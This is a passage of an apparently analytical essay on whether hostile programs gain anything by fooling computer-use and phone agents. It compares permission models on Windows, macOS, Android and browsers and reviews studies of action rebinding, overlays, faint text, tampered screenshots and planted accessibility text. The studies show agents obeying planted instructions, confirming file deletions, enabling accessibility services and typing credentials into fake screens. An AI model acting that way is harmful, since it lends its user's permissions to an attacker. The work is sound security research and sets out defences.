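A defender of the already-compromised argument can correctly reply that web pages and installers are irrelevant because the dispute is about local programs. If a program running as the same user drew the dialog, the attacker was already running code. When the case is described this way, the first premise is true by definition, so no experiment with web pages can refute it.

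The reply narrows the conclusion to dialogs known to come from a running program. A developer or a bug bounty program would have to find out what drew the window before relying on that conclusion. The agent can't tell from a screenshot, so one trained to obey fake dialogs from local malware, on the grounds that they add no risk, would also obey the same dialogs from a web page.

In the photo-viewer example, the first premise is false when the dialog is a picture on a web page, so the argument fails. The free game, the adware and the malware are all running when their windows appear, so the premise is true for them, and whether the argument holds depends on what each program could have done alone.

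The adware came with the photo viewer, so it matters who ran the installer. If the user ran it before bringing in the agent, the adware already had its rights when the agent started. If a false message led the agent to download and run the wrong installer, a test that begins with the adware's dialog starts too late, because it omits the decision that let the adware in.

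## Does running a program mean controlling the user's account?

The second premise of the already-compromised argument is that code running on the device can do whatever the user can do. This was true on Windows 98. Today it is close to true of an unsandboxed program on Windows, less true on macOS, and false of a phone app. But a permission the program lacks matters here only if an agent on the same device has it, so the permissions of both have to be checked on each system.

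### What Windows undertakes to keep apart

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists the security boundaries of Windows. Microsoft normally issues a fix for a flaw that is severe enough and defeats the purpose of a boundary or of certain security features. Nothing counts as a boundary by default unless Microsoft has named it as one.

Several of the boundaries separate programs on the same machine. One user can't read or alter another user's data without authorization, and one logon session can't read or alter another session's data without it either. (Windows creates a session when someone logs in, and the programs in it share a desktop.) An app in an AppContainer, the Windows sandbox, can reach code or data outside it only as its declared capabilities allow. The process boundary stops an "unauthorized" program from tampering with another program.

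Most of a user's programs are authorized to tamper with one another, so the process boundary protects less than it seems to. Mark Russinovich's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* (Microsoft, 2007) explains that Windows, by default, gives an account full access to its own processes. This access is why malware can copy passwords out of Edge's memory.

Suppose instead that the free game from the photo-viewer example runs in an AppContainer, a sandbox that gives it no access to the user's documents. If the game exploited a bug in the sandbox to read them, Microsoft would intend to fix the bug. If the game displays a message that persuades an agent to open a document and paste the text into the game's window, it gets the same data even though the sandbox has worked as designed. Microsoft's criteria don't mention AI agents, so they don't settle whose flaw this is, but by Raymond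 Chen's reasoning it would be the agent's.

### Steering a stronger program

Attackers were getting powerful programs to act for weaker ones long before AI agents existed. Russinovich's 2007 post about a tool for running Windows XP programs with reduced rights describes two ways malware could escape those limits. It could insert code into one of the user's normal programs, or it could send a normal program, such as Explorer, fake mouse and keyboard input that made it run code of the malware's choosing. The second method doesn't require a bug in Explorer, because Explorer responds to the fake input as it would to real input.

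Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, described the wider problem in February 2026. Before Windows Vista, any program on a desktop could control any other program's windows. If a system service with full rights showed a window on that desktop, a limited user could operate the window and perhaps gain the service's rights. People called this a shatter attack.

Windows Vista introduced integrity levels to prevent this. Each process runs at a low, medium, high or system level. Most of a user's programs run at medium, and those with administrator rights run at high. A process can't alter anything at a higher level or read the memory of a higher-level process. User Interface Privilege Isolation, which blocked the malware in Chen's Task Manager example, also lets a process send only a few types of message to the windows of higher-level processes.

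The levels are less strict about reading files. Russinovich notes that a low-level program may be able to read the user's documents even though it can't change them. An agent running at medium level could therefore let such a program delete a document, but it might not help the program read one.

Windows lets a medium-integrity program send fake clicks to other medium-integrity windows. An agent without administrator rights also runs at medium integrity, so a program running as the same user can do anything the agent can do in that user's session with a mouse and keyboard, without having to persuade a model. Controlled Folder Access protects chosen folders from suspicious programs. A program it blocks might get an agent to change the files through Explorer, which Windows trusts, but the program might also control Explorer directly. Microsoft doesn't commit to fixing bypasses of this feature.

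The comparison changes for an agent with higher rights, and the history of screen readers suggests how an agent might get them. When Windows Vista blocked programs from sending input to the windows of programs with higher rights, it also blocked screen readers, whose users could no longer read or click anything in a program running as administrator. Microsoft therefore created an exception called UI Access, which lets an accessibility program send input to those windows if it has a trusted signature and sits in a folder that only administrators can change. Google Project Zero points out that a program with this exception can type commands into an administrator's command prompt.

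The developer of a computer-use agent might want it to work in administrator windows, as a screen reader does, and could use the same exception or have the user start the agent as an administrator. A medium-level program still couldn't send fake clicks to those windows, but it could display a message for the agent to read. Windows filters the input that one program sends to another, but not what a program draws in its own window. If the agent acts on the message by clicking in an administrator window, Windows allows the clicks.

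### Administrator rights

Russinovich said in 2007 that User Account Control (UAC), the Windows feature that asks for approval before a program gets administrator rights, was not a security boundary. A program that an administrator approves runs in the same account as the administrator's other programs, so malware in that account can tamper with files the approved program will load. Microsoft accepted this for convenience and compatibility, and did not treat ways around the prompt as security bugs. Its current servicing criteria, revised in May 2026, still list UAC among the features that Microsoft doesn't commit to servicing.

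Microsoft has since built a stronger version called Administrator protection. Approved programs run under a hidden, separate account, and their administrator rights end when they close. The user confirms each approval through Windows Hello, using a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft's *Administrator protection* still described the feature as "a new security boundary" and said Microsoft would fix any reported security bugs.

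Google Project Zero found nine ways around Administrator Protection, five of which came from its exception for accessibility programs. Those five let an attacker go from running a limited program to having administrator rights without the user seeing a prompt. Microsoft fixed all nine. It had included the feature in an October 2025 update and then withdrew it. In March 2026 it turned the feature back on for testers (Microsoft, *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)*, 2026). STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) lists a further bypass, rated high in severity, which has an official fix.

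Microsoft then dropped the promise. In the release notes *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), it says that Administrator protection is starting to roll out, off by default, and is "not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft's servicing criteria don't list it either.

Microsoft's label matters less to an attacker than what the program can do. The adware in the photo-viewer example gains nothing from fooling an agent with administrator rights if it can already bypass UAC. Some bypasses have been public for years, and Project Zero came across one written for UAC that still worked against early versions of Administrator protection. If a program can use one of these on the machine in question, then the protected setting already belongs in $R(P)$, what the program can reach alone, and the agent adds nothing. This supports the already-compromised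 argument, at least for capable malware on a PC with ordinary UAC. A tester has to try the program on the machine to learn whether a bypass works, because Microsoft's list of boundaries doesn't show that.

Like the program, the agent may lack administrator rights. Windows shows the User Account Control (UAC) prompt on the secure desktop by default, so an agent running as an ordinary program can't click "Yes". The agent differs from the program in this respect only if someone has started the agent with administrator rights or weakened the prompt.

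### Consent for each app on macOS

On macOS, a program running under the user's account still needs the user's consent for many things. wts.dev's *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched* explains the system that handles this, Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC). TCC groups protected resources, such as the microphone, into services. When an app first wants to use a service, the user has to agree, and macOS records the answer in a database that it checks on later attempts. TCC also covers the camera, screen recording, control of other apps, and files in places such as the Documents folder.

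macOS also has to decide whose consent counts when an app starts other processes. It usually treats the main app as responsible for them, so if the user has let an app use the microphone, a helper process started by that app can use it too.

A new program on a Mac can therefore run and open a window without permission to see the rest of the screen or click in other apps. Claude's computer-use feature needs both permissions. If the program displays a message that gets the agent to take a screenshot of the user's bank statement and save it where the program can read it, the program gains a picture it could not have taken itself. On Windows, a program running as the same user could usually have taken the picture without the agent.

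The program could request permission to record the screen itself, but that request would name the program and give the user a chance to refuse. When the agent takes the screenshot, macOS relies on consent that the user gave earlier for the agent, and the user may see no new request. People do agree to requests like the program's, and if this user would have agreed, the agent has made little difference.

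The program might also try to start the agent, as the Nx malware did with command-line tools. If it starts the agent directly, macOS will normally treat the program as responsible for the new process and check whether the program has the necessary consents. The program lacks them, so an agent already running with its own consents is more useful to it.

### The ChatGPT Atlas case

The researcher behind wts.dev found that, without any on-screen trick, a local program could use permissions the user had granted to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's Chromium-based web browser. Atlas consists of two apps. The user sees the one OpenAI wrote, which starts a second app to handle web pages, a version of Chromium with no windows of its own.

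Atlas can use a different second app in place of the one supplied with it. An attacker who could already run a program on the Mac could exploit this to make Atlas start the attacker's own app. Because Atlas had started the app, macOS held Atlas responsible for it and gave it every permission the user had given Atlas.

Suppose the user once let Atlas use the microphone and then stopped using the browser. Before the attack, the malicious program has no access to the microphone, and requesting it might make the user suspicious. After the attack, the program can listen through Atlas, and the macOS menu bar shows Atlas as the app using the microphone. The researcher found that this could work without an Atlas window or dock icon, and withheld the details to avoid encouraging abuse.

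OpenAI decided not to patch the bug. The researcher blames Chrome's policy of excluding local attacks, which Chromium-based projects tend to inherit. It would be awkward for OpenAI to abandon the policy alone, because people would then report local flaws that Atlas had inherited from Chromium, whose developers had already declined to fix them. OpenAI could accept only reports of flaws in its own code, but that code is often hard to separate from Chromium's. The researcher also accepts that bounty programs have to limit their workload, and concedes that the bug is "arguably not a 'hack'".

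wts.dev's case against the policy starts from one of Chrome's reasons for it. As the researcher summarizes it, a local attacker can modify other running apps, so defending any one of them is pointless. This is largely true on Windows, as the example of Edge's passwords shows. But the researcher considers code injection "essentially dead on macOS", so there malware can't normally enter another app and use its consents. A flaw like the one in Atlas gives malware a way to do so, and the harm falls on the user's microphone or files even if the browser itself is unaffected.

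Chrome's policy has spread to software built on Chromium. The maintainers of Electron, a Chromium-based framework for desktop apps, cited it in 2024 when they disputed the severity ratings of several reported flaws. Discord, which is built on Electron, has rejected local reports for the same reason. The researcher found that an attacker could alter Discord's files and use the app to record keystrokes if the user had given it permission to monitor them. The makers of Ghostty, a terminal app, responded differently. When the researcher reported that Ghostty would immediately run any program passed to it, they added a prompt, so such a flaw can evidently be fixed, at least in a small app.

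The strongest reply to the researcher is that the user has already run malware, which is a serious problem with or without Atlas. The researcher agrees that this makes the bug less dangerous in one respect than a flaw any website could exploit. Still, the program got access to a microphone the user had never let it use, which is a new ability by Chen's standard. Chromium makes an exception for local privilege escalation, and the Atlas bug seems to fall under it if consent to use the microphone counts as a privilege.

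The Atlas bug has the same structure as an on-screen injection, but it isn't one, because the attacker doesn't need to show anything to an AI model. A program that lacks a permission gets a program that has it to do the work, and the operating system checks the second program's permissions instead of the first's. Atlas is a confused deputy, as an agent that followed an injected instruction would be. OpenAI could remove the mechanism or restrict which app Atlas will start. The equivalent weakness is harder to remove from an agent, because the agent is meant to act on what it reads on the screen.

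### Phones and browser extensions

Android normally sandboxes each app by running it under its own user ID, so installing a malicious game doesn't give its maker access to the user's messages or bank account. A phone agent that can open and tap in other apps may be able to reach both, so the agent can have much more access than the malicious program does.

Browsers similarly limit each extension to the sites and browser features it declares it needs. An extension that can change pages only on a single recipe site can put a message on those pages, but it can't read the user's email in another tab, which an agent working in the same browser often can. Some extensions have permission to read and change every site the user visits, and an agent that works only with web pages would add much less to what those extensions can already do.

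### Where the agent runs

In the cases so far, the agent runs on the user's own desktop, as many agents do. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session and whose commands and tools can be confined to containers. Containers limit what a command can do, but they are less effective for an agent that also clicks in the user's windows. If the agent clicks Delete in Explorer, Explorer deletes the file with the user's rights.

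In the Windows agent workspace, the agent runs under a separate standard account, without administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The workspace also has its own Windows session and desktop, with a limited view of the user's. The agent can ask to use six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview versions, the user can choose for each agent whether to allow this always, never, or only after a prompt each time. The agent can also open anything that every account on the device can access.

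Microsoft says that the workspace relies on recognized boundaries that it will defend under its servicing criteria. These are most likely the user and session boundaries. They also limit what can reach the agent's screen, since a program on the user's desktop shouldn't be able to draw a window on the agent's desktop. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) gives protection against interface spoofing and injected input as reasons to run agents in separate sessions.

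Microsoft's warning about malicious instructions in interface elements still applies, because such instructions can get into the workspace. The agent can open a web page, or a document that a program has left in Downloads. By default it can also use any app that was installed for all users, which might include the photo viewer and its adware. But an app that the agent starts there runs under the agent's account. If the app has no sandbox, it starts with roughly the agent's rights to files, so it would gain little by fooling the agent. The second premise is therefore close to true for unsandboxed programs inside the workspace, except that the account is the agent's more limited one rather than the user's.

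For programs outside the workspace, the benefit of influencing the agent is more mixed. A program running as the user can already open the six folders, so it gains nothing from the agent's access to them. But the agent has its own account, and the program shouldn't be able to read what the agent keeps there. If the agent has signed in to an online store from that account, the program might be able to place orders by leaving a persuasive document in Downloads. A sandboxed app without access to the user's files would gain a lot from even the six folders, though it would first need a way to get its message to the agent.

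Few people can be relying on these protections yet. Microsoft began offering the workspace to testers in November 2025, together with an agent called Copilot Actions (Microsoft, *Copilot on Windows*, 2025). In mid-2026, Microsoft's support page still described the workspace as a preview that is off by default and that only an administrator can turn on.

Microsoft has been working on a broader set of containers for agents. In June 2026 it announced an early preview that would include separate sessions, but at first only non-interactive ones, which seem unsuited to an agent that works by looking at a desktop. The August update added containers for individual processes, along with a preview feature that lets Windows mark a process as belonging to an agent and pass the mark on to any process it starts. The mark may help an investigator work out afterward that an agent changed a setting, but it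 doesn't show the agent which program drew the dialog that prompted the change.

### Comparing the two sets of rights

An agent with fewer rights than the attacker's program offers it no new permissions, provided that "fewer" means that the program has every permission the agent has. Let $S_P$ be the program's permissions and $S_A$ the agent's, counting access to online accounts as a permission. Let $H(S)$ be the set of harmful outcomes that someone with the permissions $S$ could bring about. The marginal gain is then limited by:

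$$G \subseteq H(S_P \cup S_A) \setminus H(S_P)$$

If the program already has every permission the agent has ($S_A \subseteq S_P$), the union is just $S_P$ and the agent adds nothing. The number of permissions doesn't matter, since an agent with three can add something to a program with thirty if the program lacks one of the three.

The union of permissions matters because some harms require both the program's permissions and the agent's. For example, a game might have internet access but be unable to open documents, while an agent can open documents but has no internet access. Neither could publish the user's tax return alone, but if the agent copied the text into the game's window, the game could upload it. Someone who checked only what the agent could do by itself would miss this risk.

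The formula gives an upper limit on the attacker's gain, which may be smaller or zero if the agent refuses the request or asks the user first. In the table, "possible" means only that the agent has a useful right that the program lacks.

| Program's starting rights | Agent's rights | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Windows app in an AppContainer, no access to documents | The user's rights, in the user's session | Possible: documents and most of what the account can do |
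| Windows app in an AppContainer, no access to documents | Separate account with the six folders | Possible: files in those folders, if the app can get a message to the agent |
| Same-user program on Windows | The user's rights, in the user's session | None from permissions |
| Same-user program on Windows | Separate account with the six folders | None from the folders; possible from accounts that only the agent is signed in to |
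| Same-user program on Windows | Administrator rights | Possible: protected settings and files, unless the program has its own way around UAC |
| Windows program with administrator rights | Any rights on the same device | None from device permissions |
| Unsandboxed macOS program without TCC consents | Screen recording and control of other apps | Possible: what is on the screen and what those apps can do |
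| Unsandboxed macOS program with the same TCC consents as the agent | Screen recording and control of other apps | None from those consents |
| Android app with few permissions | Can open and operate other apps | Possible: data and actions in those apps |
| Browser extension limited to one site | Can use every open tab | Possible: the user's accounts on other sites |

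## Apps with few permissions that act through a phone agent

The argument that the device is already compromised is weakest here, because an Android game that can reach only its own data has much to gain from a phone agent that can text the user's contacts, delete photos and shop in other apps. But the game still needs a way to make the agent do these things for the game's benefit.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

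Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, the standard account of this problem, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

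The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and it had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when it was written and became unsafe later, when the compiler received the license. His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for that file.

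A phone agent has a similar weakness. The user grants its permissions, but it decides what to tap based on the screen, and any app can draw in its own window. A tap records only a position, not which app the agent meant to use, just as the file name didn't record whose authority the compiler meant to use.

Long before it had AI agents, Android had confused deputies, which are apps that use their permissions on behalf of other apps that lack them. In 2011, *Permission Re-Delegation*, by Felt, Wang and colleagues, found that 320 of 872 Android apps held sensitive permissions and also accepted requests from other apps. The researchers built working attacks on 15 flaws in five of Android's core system apps. For example, the Settings app would turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off for any app that sent it the right message. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws,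 even though an attacker needed an app on the phone to exploit them.

An app can escalate its privileges through an agent if the app lacks some permission, the agent has it, and the app can influence how the agent uses it. A tester can check the first two conditions by comparing the app's permissions with the agent's. Checking the third usually takes an experiment, because it depends on how the agent responds to what the app shows it.

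Phone agents meet the second condition in several ways. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that manufacturers build into their phones with system privileges, ordinary apps that rely on Android's accessibility features, and agents that run on a computer and control the phone through its debugging connection. ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant is a built-in agent. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) reports that it uses a permission called INJECT_EVENTS to simulate taps in other apps.

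### Taps that land in another app

A 2026 study introduced an attack on Android agents called action rebinding. The attacker's app shows an ordinary screen with a button that suits the user's task. The agent takes a screenshot, and while the model is still processing it, the app brings a different app to the front, a step that requires no special permission. The model chooses to tap the button it saw, but the tap lands on whatever the second app has in that position, perhaps a button that sends a message or grants a permission. Android accepts the tap because the agent is allowed to tap there.

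The researchers built the attack into an open-source notes app, which they said had none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as microphone access. They tested it against six open-source agents on a phone running Android 15. The 15 tasks included taking a photo, sending a text message, uninstalling an app, deleting files and buying something online.

| Agent | Tasks completed, of 15 | Average delay between screenshot and tap, by task | Accepted a deletion dialog after a neutral screen | Accepted it after a screen that made it plausible |
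|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 15 | 10.96–15.43 s | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 15 | 10.95–11.98 s | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 14 (1 unsupported) | 9.90–11.19 s | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| AppAgent | 10 | Not reported | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| mobiagent | 13 (1 unsupported) | 5.50–5.58 s | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| AutoGLM | 13 | 4.18–5.18 s | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The attack worked in 80 of the 88 combinations of agent and task that the agents supported. Redirecting a single tap worked every time, and one tap was enough to take a photo, send a text or install an app. The agents' slowness helps explain the success rate. Even the fastest agent took more than four seconds between reading the screen and tapping, and each agent's delay was consistent enough for an attacker to measure in advance.

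Attacks that needed several taps relied on the agent returning to the attacker's app. After a redirected tap, the agent usually noticed that it was in the wrong app and tried to resume the user's task. To do so, it reopened the attacker's app, which could then redirect the next tap. In a separate test of five agents, three returned every time and the other two did so in 45.7% of cases. Restricting an agent to a few approved apps made the problem worse, because the agent treated the unexpected app as an error and took the shortest route back to the attacker's app.

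Confirmation dialogs were a better obstacle. In this test, the attack led to a dialog for confirming the deletion of all the selected files. The agents refused in 59 of 60 trials when the notes app's previous screen was unrelated to deletion, but accepted in 34 of 60 when that screen had shown a message that the phone's cache was full and needed clearing. Only AutoGLM went from never accepting to always accepting, so "0% to 100%" describes the attacker's best case. Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent still refused seven times out of ten.

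The researchers distinguish the cache message from prompt injection because it contains no hostile command and the agent keeps pursuing the user's goal. But the user never asked for any files to be deleted, and the message was there to get the agent to agree to the deletion, which makes it a mild form of on-screen injection. Action rebinding as a whole is mainly click redirection, with some persuasion added where the attack has to get past a dialog.

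The most lasting gain involved Android's accessibility settings. An app that the user registers as an accessibility service can read the screen and act in other apps, and turning one on takes several menus. Once the notes app had opened the settings page, agents often completed the remaining steps without further prompting, reasoning that the app needed the service to work properly. The app can then act without the agent because its own permissions have grown, much as a web page's reach grows when an agent installs malware for it.

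None of the 67 scanning engines on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged the app. They had little to detect because the agent carries out the harmful step in another app. But another tool, MobSF, rated the app's request to post notifications as dangerous. The researchers used notifications to bring some agents back for another tap, so their description of an app without dangerous permissions fits the single-tap attacks better than the longest chains.

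### What the app could already do

Action rebinding needs very few permissions. Other attacks on phone agents need more, which makes it less clear how much risk the agent adds. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested seven attacks on five open-source agents that run on a computer and control the phone through its debugging connection. The malicious app ran on two phones with their built-in protections intact. The table lists the permission each attack required.

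| Attack | Permission the app needs | What the app gets | Agents affected, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text too faint for a person to notice | Drawing over other apps | Text in the agent's screenshot | 5 |
| Text behind the screen's rounded corners | Drawing over other apps | Text in the agent's screenshot | 5 |
| Fake login screen | Accessibility | Login details that the agent types | 5 |
| Altered screenshot file | Shared storage | Control of what the agent sees | 4 |
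| Listening to text the agent sends to the keyboard | None | That text, including passwords | 3 |
| Reading text as it enters any app | Accessibility | That text, including passwords | 5 |
| Commands on the connected computer | Depends on how the text reaches the agent | The ability to run programs on the computer | 4 |

According to the study's summary, a malicious app can hijack agents and run commands "even without any privilege permissions", but only one attack in the table needs no permission. That attack targets agents that enter text by broadcasting it inside the phone to a special keyboard app. Any other app can register to receive the same broadcast, so an app with no permissions can collect passwords and verification codes. This is a clear gain for the attacker, although the app only listens and doesn't steer the agent.

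For the two attacks that need accessibility access, the agent adds very little risk. An app with this access can read text typed into any app, whether the user or the agent types it. The fake login screen appeared when the agent opened WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, and every agent typed the user's details into it in all 20 trials. But the app that showed the fake screen could have stolen the password without deceiving the agent, by letting it log in to the real WeChat and reading the password as it was typed. The agent makes a difference only if it types a password that the user would never have typed on that phone.

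Permission to draw over other apps doesn't let an app send messages or open the user's files, so the app would gain a lot by controlling an agent. But the user has to grant this permission, so *MobileProbe* (2026), a security evaluation of phone agents, treats such overlays as unavailable to an unprivileged attacker. An app with this permission is also already a threat to people, because it can cover a real button with a false one.

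The evidence that faint text controls an agent is also weaker than the table suggests. Zhang's team displayed a harmless sentence and counted a success when the model could read it. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials even at 2% opacity. For the text behind the rounded corners, the team counted a success when the model recognized a planted command. A model must read an instruction to follow it, but many models ignore hostile instructions they have read.

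In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents obeyed instructions planted in places such as notifications, overlays, calendar entries and contact notes. They also planted instructions that weren't visible on screen but were included in the description an app supplies for screen readers, which many phone agents also read. An app writes that description for its own window, so this route doesn't require permission to draw over other apps. In nearly all cases, the instruction was to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer.

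| Agent | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | Gemma4 31B | 82.2% |
| MobileRun | Qwen3.6 35B | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use | Gemma4 31B | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use | Qwen3.6 35B | 15.0% |

The spread is wide even though both models are openly available and similar in size, so the choice of model and the design of the agent both matter a lot. The figures show that the third condition for escalation often holds for these agents. They don't show what an attacker would gain. A build number is harmless, and an attack counted as successful if the number merely appeared in the agent's responses or logs, which a malicious app might have no way to read.

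### From the phone to the computer

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attack with the largest gain let a malicious phone app run a command on the user's computer. The user asks AppAgent, which runs on the computer, to send a WeChat message to a friend. The malicious app has permission to draw over other apps and to use shared storage. It draws a faint notice on the screen with an instruction to wait before taking the next screenshot. It then alters the screenshot file in shared storage before the computer collects it, adding what looks like an instruction about what to type. AppAgent puts the text to be typed into a command on the computer without separating it from the rest of the command, so the computer runs part of the text as a command.

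In the demonstration, the command only wrote a small file, but a real attacker could have installed malware. Before the attack, the app was confined to an Android sandbox. Afterward, it could run commands on a different machine with the rights of whoever had started the agent. No phone permission grants that access, so nearly everything the attacker gains on the computer is beyond what the compromised app already had.

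The final step relied on an ordinary programming error in four of the five agents, and a test command reached the computer in all 20 trials on each of them. Open-AutoGLM did not have the error because it encodes text before sending it, so the computer does not treat any of it as a command. The other developers could fix the error without improving the model's judgment. A successful injection would then still make the agent type the wrong thing on the phone, but it would no longer reach the computer by this route.

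### Commercial agents and ordinary phones

Most of the agents in these experiments are research tools or open-source projects. The agents that run on a computer also need the phone's debugging connection, an Android developer feature that most people never turn on. That connection lets the agent take screenshots and tap in other apps, so without it those agents have no access for a malicious app to exploit. Zhang's team present their results as evidence that the attacks are feasible, not of how often they would succeed in everyday use. They exclude built-in assistants and iPhones, which need separate tests because built-in assistants have different permissions and Apple doesn't let apps draw over one another.

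The study by Wu and colleagues is more useful on commercial products. It tested nine agents against 11 attacks. Five were research frameworks running on GPT-4o. The other four were commercial agents, some of them built into phones, whose names the researchers withheld. The malicious app looked harmless and could have persuaded the user to let it draw over other apps.

In one test, the app put a transparent window over a button so that the agent's tap went to the attacker. In another, a pop-up appeared just after the agent had decided where to tap. The paper's introduction says that both attacks worked on every agent, but its results table shows each working on seven of nine. All five research frameworks failed both tests in all ten trials. Of the four commercial agents, one passed both tests, one failed both, and two failed one each.

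The commercial agents resisted misleading text better than the research frameworks did. On-screen instructions diverted each of the five research frameworks in two to ten of its ten trials. Three of the commercial agents never followed the instructions. The fourth followed them in eight of ten trials when it worked from images, and in none when it worked from the structure of the screen. Many of the built-in agents' actions followed fixed scripts, which a false message has less chance to change. But a script doesn't help when the agent's tap lands on the wrong thing, and the late pop-up still worked against two of the three agents that ignored the text.

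Unlike the frameworks, all four commercial agents opened other apps through links that contained details of the task. A malicious app that registered for the same kind of link could receive those links instead. In one test, a link to a navigation app contained the start and end of the user's route, which could be their home and workplace. An app without location permission could therefore learn both addresses. Like the keyboard broadcast, this leak involves no deception on the screen, so a benchmark of on-screen injection would miss it.

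Wu's team tested these products in 2025, and they may have changed since. The results still suggest that the problem isn't limited to research prototypes. A built-in assistant may resist a false message better than an open-source agent, but it often has more system privileges, so a redirected tap could do more damage.

### Checking the screen before the tap

Wu's team modified Mobile-Agent-v2 so that it checks the screen again just before it acts, ties each action more closely to a particular element on the screen, and requires a closer match between the user's request and the text it relies on. The table gives the results of ten trials for each attack.

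| Attack on Mobile-Agent-v2 | Successes before the changes | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent window over a button | 10 | 0 |
| Late pop-up | 10 | 0 |
| Fake app with a real app's icon and name | 10 | 0 |
| Misleading text on the screen | 10 | 2 |
| Fake button or search box | 9 | 2 |

The three changes were introduced together, so the results don't show how much the second look contributed. Of the three, it addresses late pop-ups most directly, and it should also help against action rebinding, since both attacks change the screen after the agent has decided what to do. An attacker could still change the screen between the second look and the tap. That would leave much less time than the four to fifteen seconds in the rebinding experiments, but the attack might still occasionally succeed.

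Zhang's team suggest, but didn't test, a related check that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the screen. The agent would query Android for the app in front before and after each action, and start again if it found an unexpected app. They also recommend sending screenshots to the computer without saving them as files on the phone. MobA, one of their five agents, already does this, and it was the only one to resist the altered screenshots.

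Asking the user to confirm risky actions may not protect them, because the agent may answer the prompt itself. Agents in the rebinding study could answer deletion dialogs, and a plausible story led them to confirm more than half. Even if only the user can answer, a false screen can make a dangerous action look routine, so a model that decides which actions are risky may not ask. Zhang's team therefore want the decision to ask to depend on what the action does, regardless of how the model interprets the screen.

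### Taking rights away from the agent

Felt's team proposed a stricter remedy for Android in 2011, called IPC Inspection. When an app with many permissions receives a message from an app with fewer, the operating system temporarily reduces the first app's permissions to those that both hold. In their tests, this stopped every attack they had found. If Android did the same to an agent with permissions $S_A$ that had looked at the window of an app with permissions $S_P$, the agent would keep only:

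$$S_A' = S_A \cap S_P$$

The app could then do nothing through the agent that its own permissions didn't already allow, which would protect against redirected taps as well as false messages. Felt and colleagues expected most apps to need few changes, but the restriction would severely limit phone agents, which exist largely to carry information from one app to another. An agent that had looked up a recipe could no longer text the ingredients to the user's partner, because the recipe app can't send texts.

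Mandatory access control is more selective. The system enforces fixed rules that neither a program nor a model can override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that work by calling named tools, such as one that sends an email. The paper's system, SEAgent, labels each tool by how sensitive its action is and whether its output comes from a trusted source. During a task, it keeps a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others, and it checks the graph against its rules before each call. One rule blocks a tool from making a moderately or highly sensitive change if unverified outside information has reached that tool.

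On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent. With SEAgent, none succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. In a test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms when the task needed one or two tools, but it wrongly stopped 5.13% of tasks that needed three or more. Both false alarms came after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled as unverified. Accuracy was also lower with SEAgent. In a version of the test with its memory feature turned on, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent.

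The evidence on confused deputies is a single case study, which Ji and colleagues used because they had no large benchmark for this kind of attack. In it, a malicious browser agent sends a smart-lock agent a request to unlock the front door, and SEAgent blocks the request because it can trace the request to an untrusted source.

SEAgent would be hard to apply to a phone agent that works by tapping. A tool that unlocks a door can have a fixed label, but a tap at given coordinates might unlock the door or turn a page, depending on which app is in front when it lands. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues more broadly that access rules designed for named tools don't suit many agents that operate computers, browsers and phones. A rule that blocks sensitive actions after any unverified input could also stop much of the work that people want agents to do, because most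 of what a phone agent reads comes from apps and websites that no one has verified for this purpose.

The operating system is better placed to limit taps because it records which app is in front when each one arrives. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) proposes AgentSentry, which limits the agent's permissions to those the user's current task requires. If the task is to write a note, the agent can't send a text, so a tap that lands on a Send button in the messaging app should have no effect. By contrast, the restriction that backfired in the rebinding study influenced where the agent went next but evidently didn't stop a tap from landing in the wrong app. Even with AgentSentry, an attacker can still misuse whatever permissions the real task needs. If the user did ask the agent to text someone, a false on-screen message might change the recipient.

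Other designs put the controls into Android itself. *AOHP* (2026) presents a modified Android that can track sensitive data and hide it from an agent. *ActReal* (2026) describes Aura, which gives each app its own sandboxed agent and has a central component check what those agents may do. The published evidence for AgentSentry is a demonstration, and the evidence for AOHP's security features is a case study, so it is too early to say how often either would stop a redirected tap.

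## Programs that already hold the user's full rights

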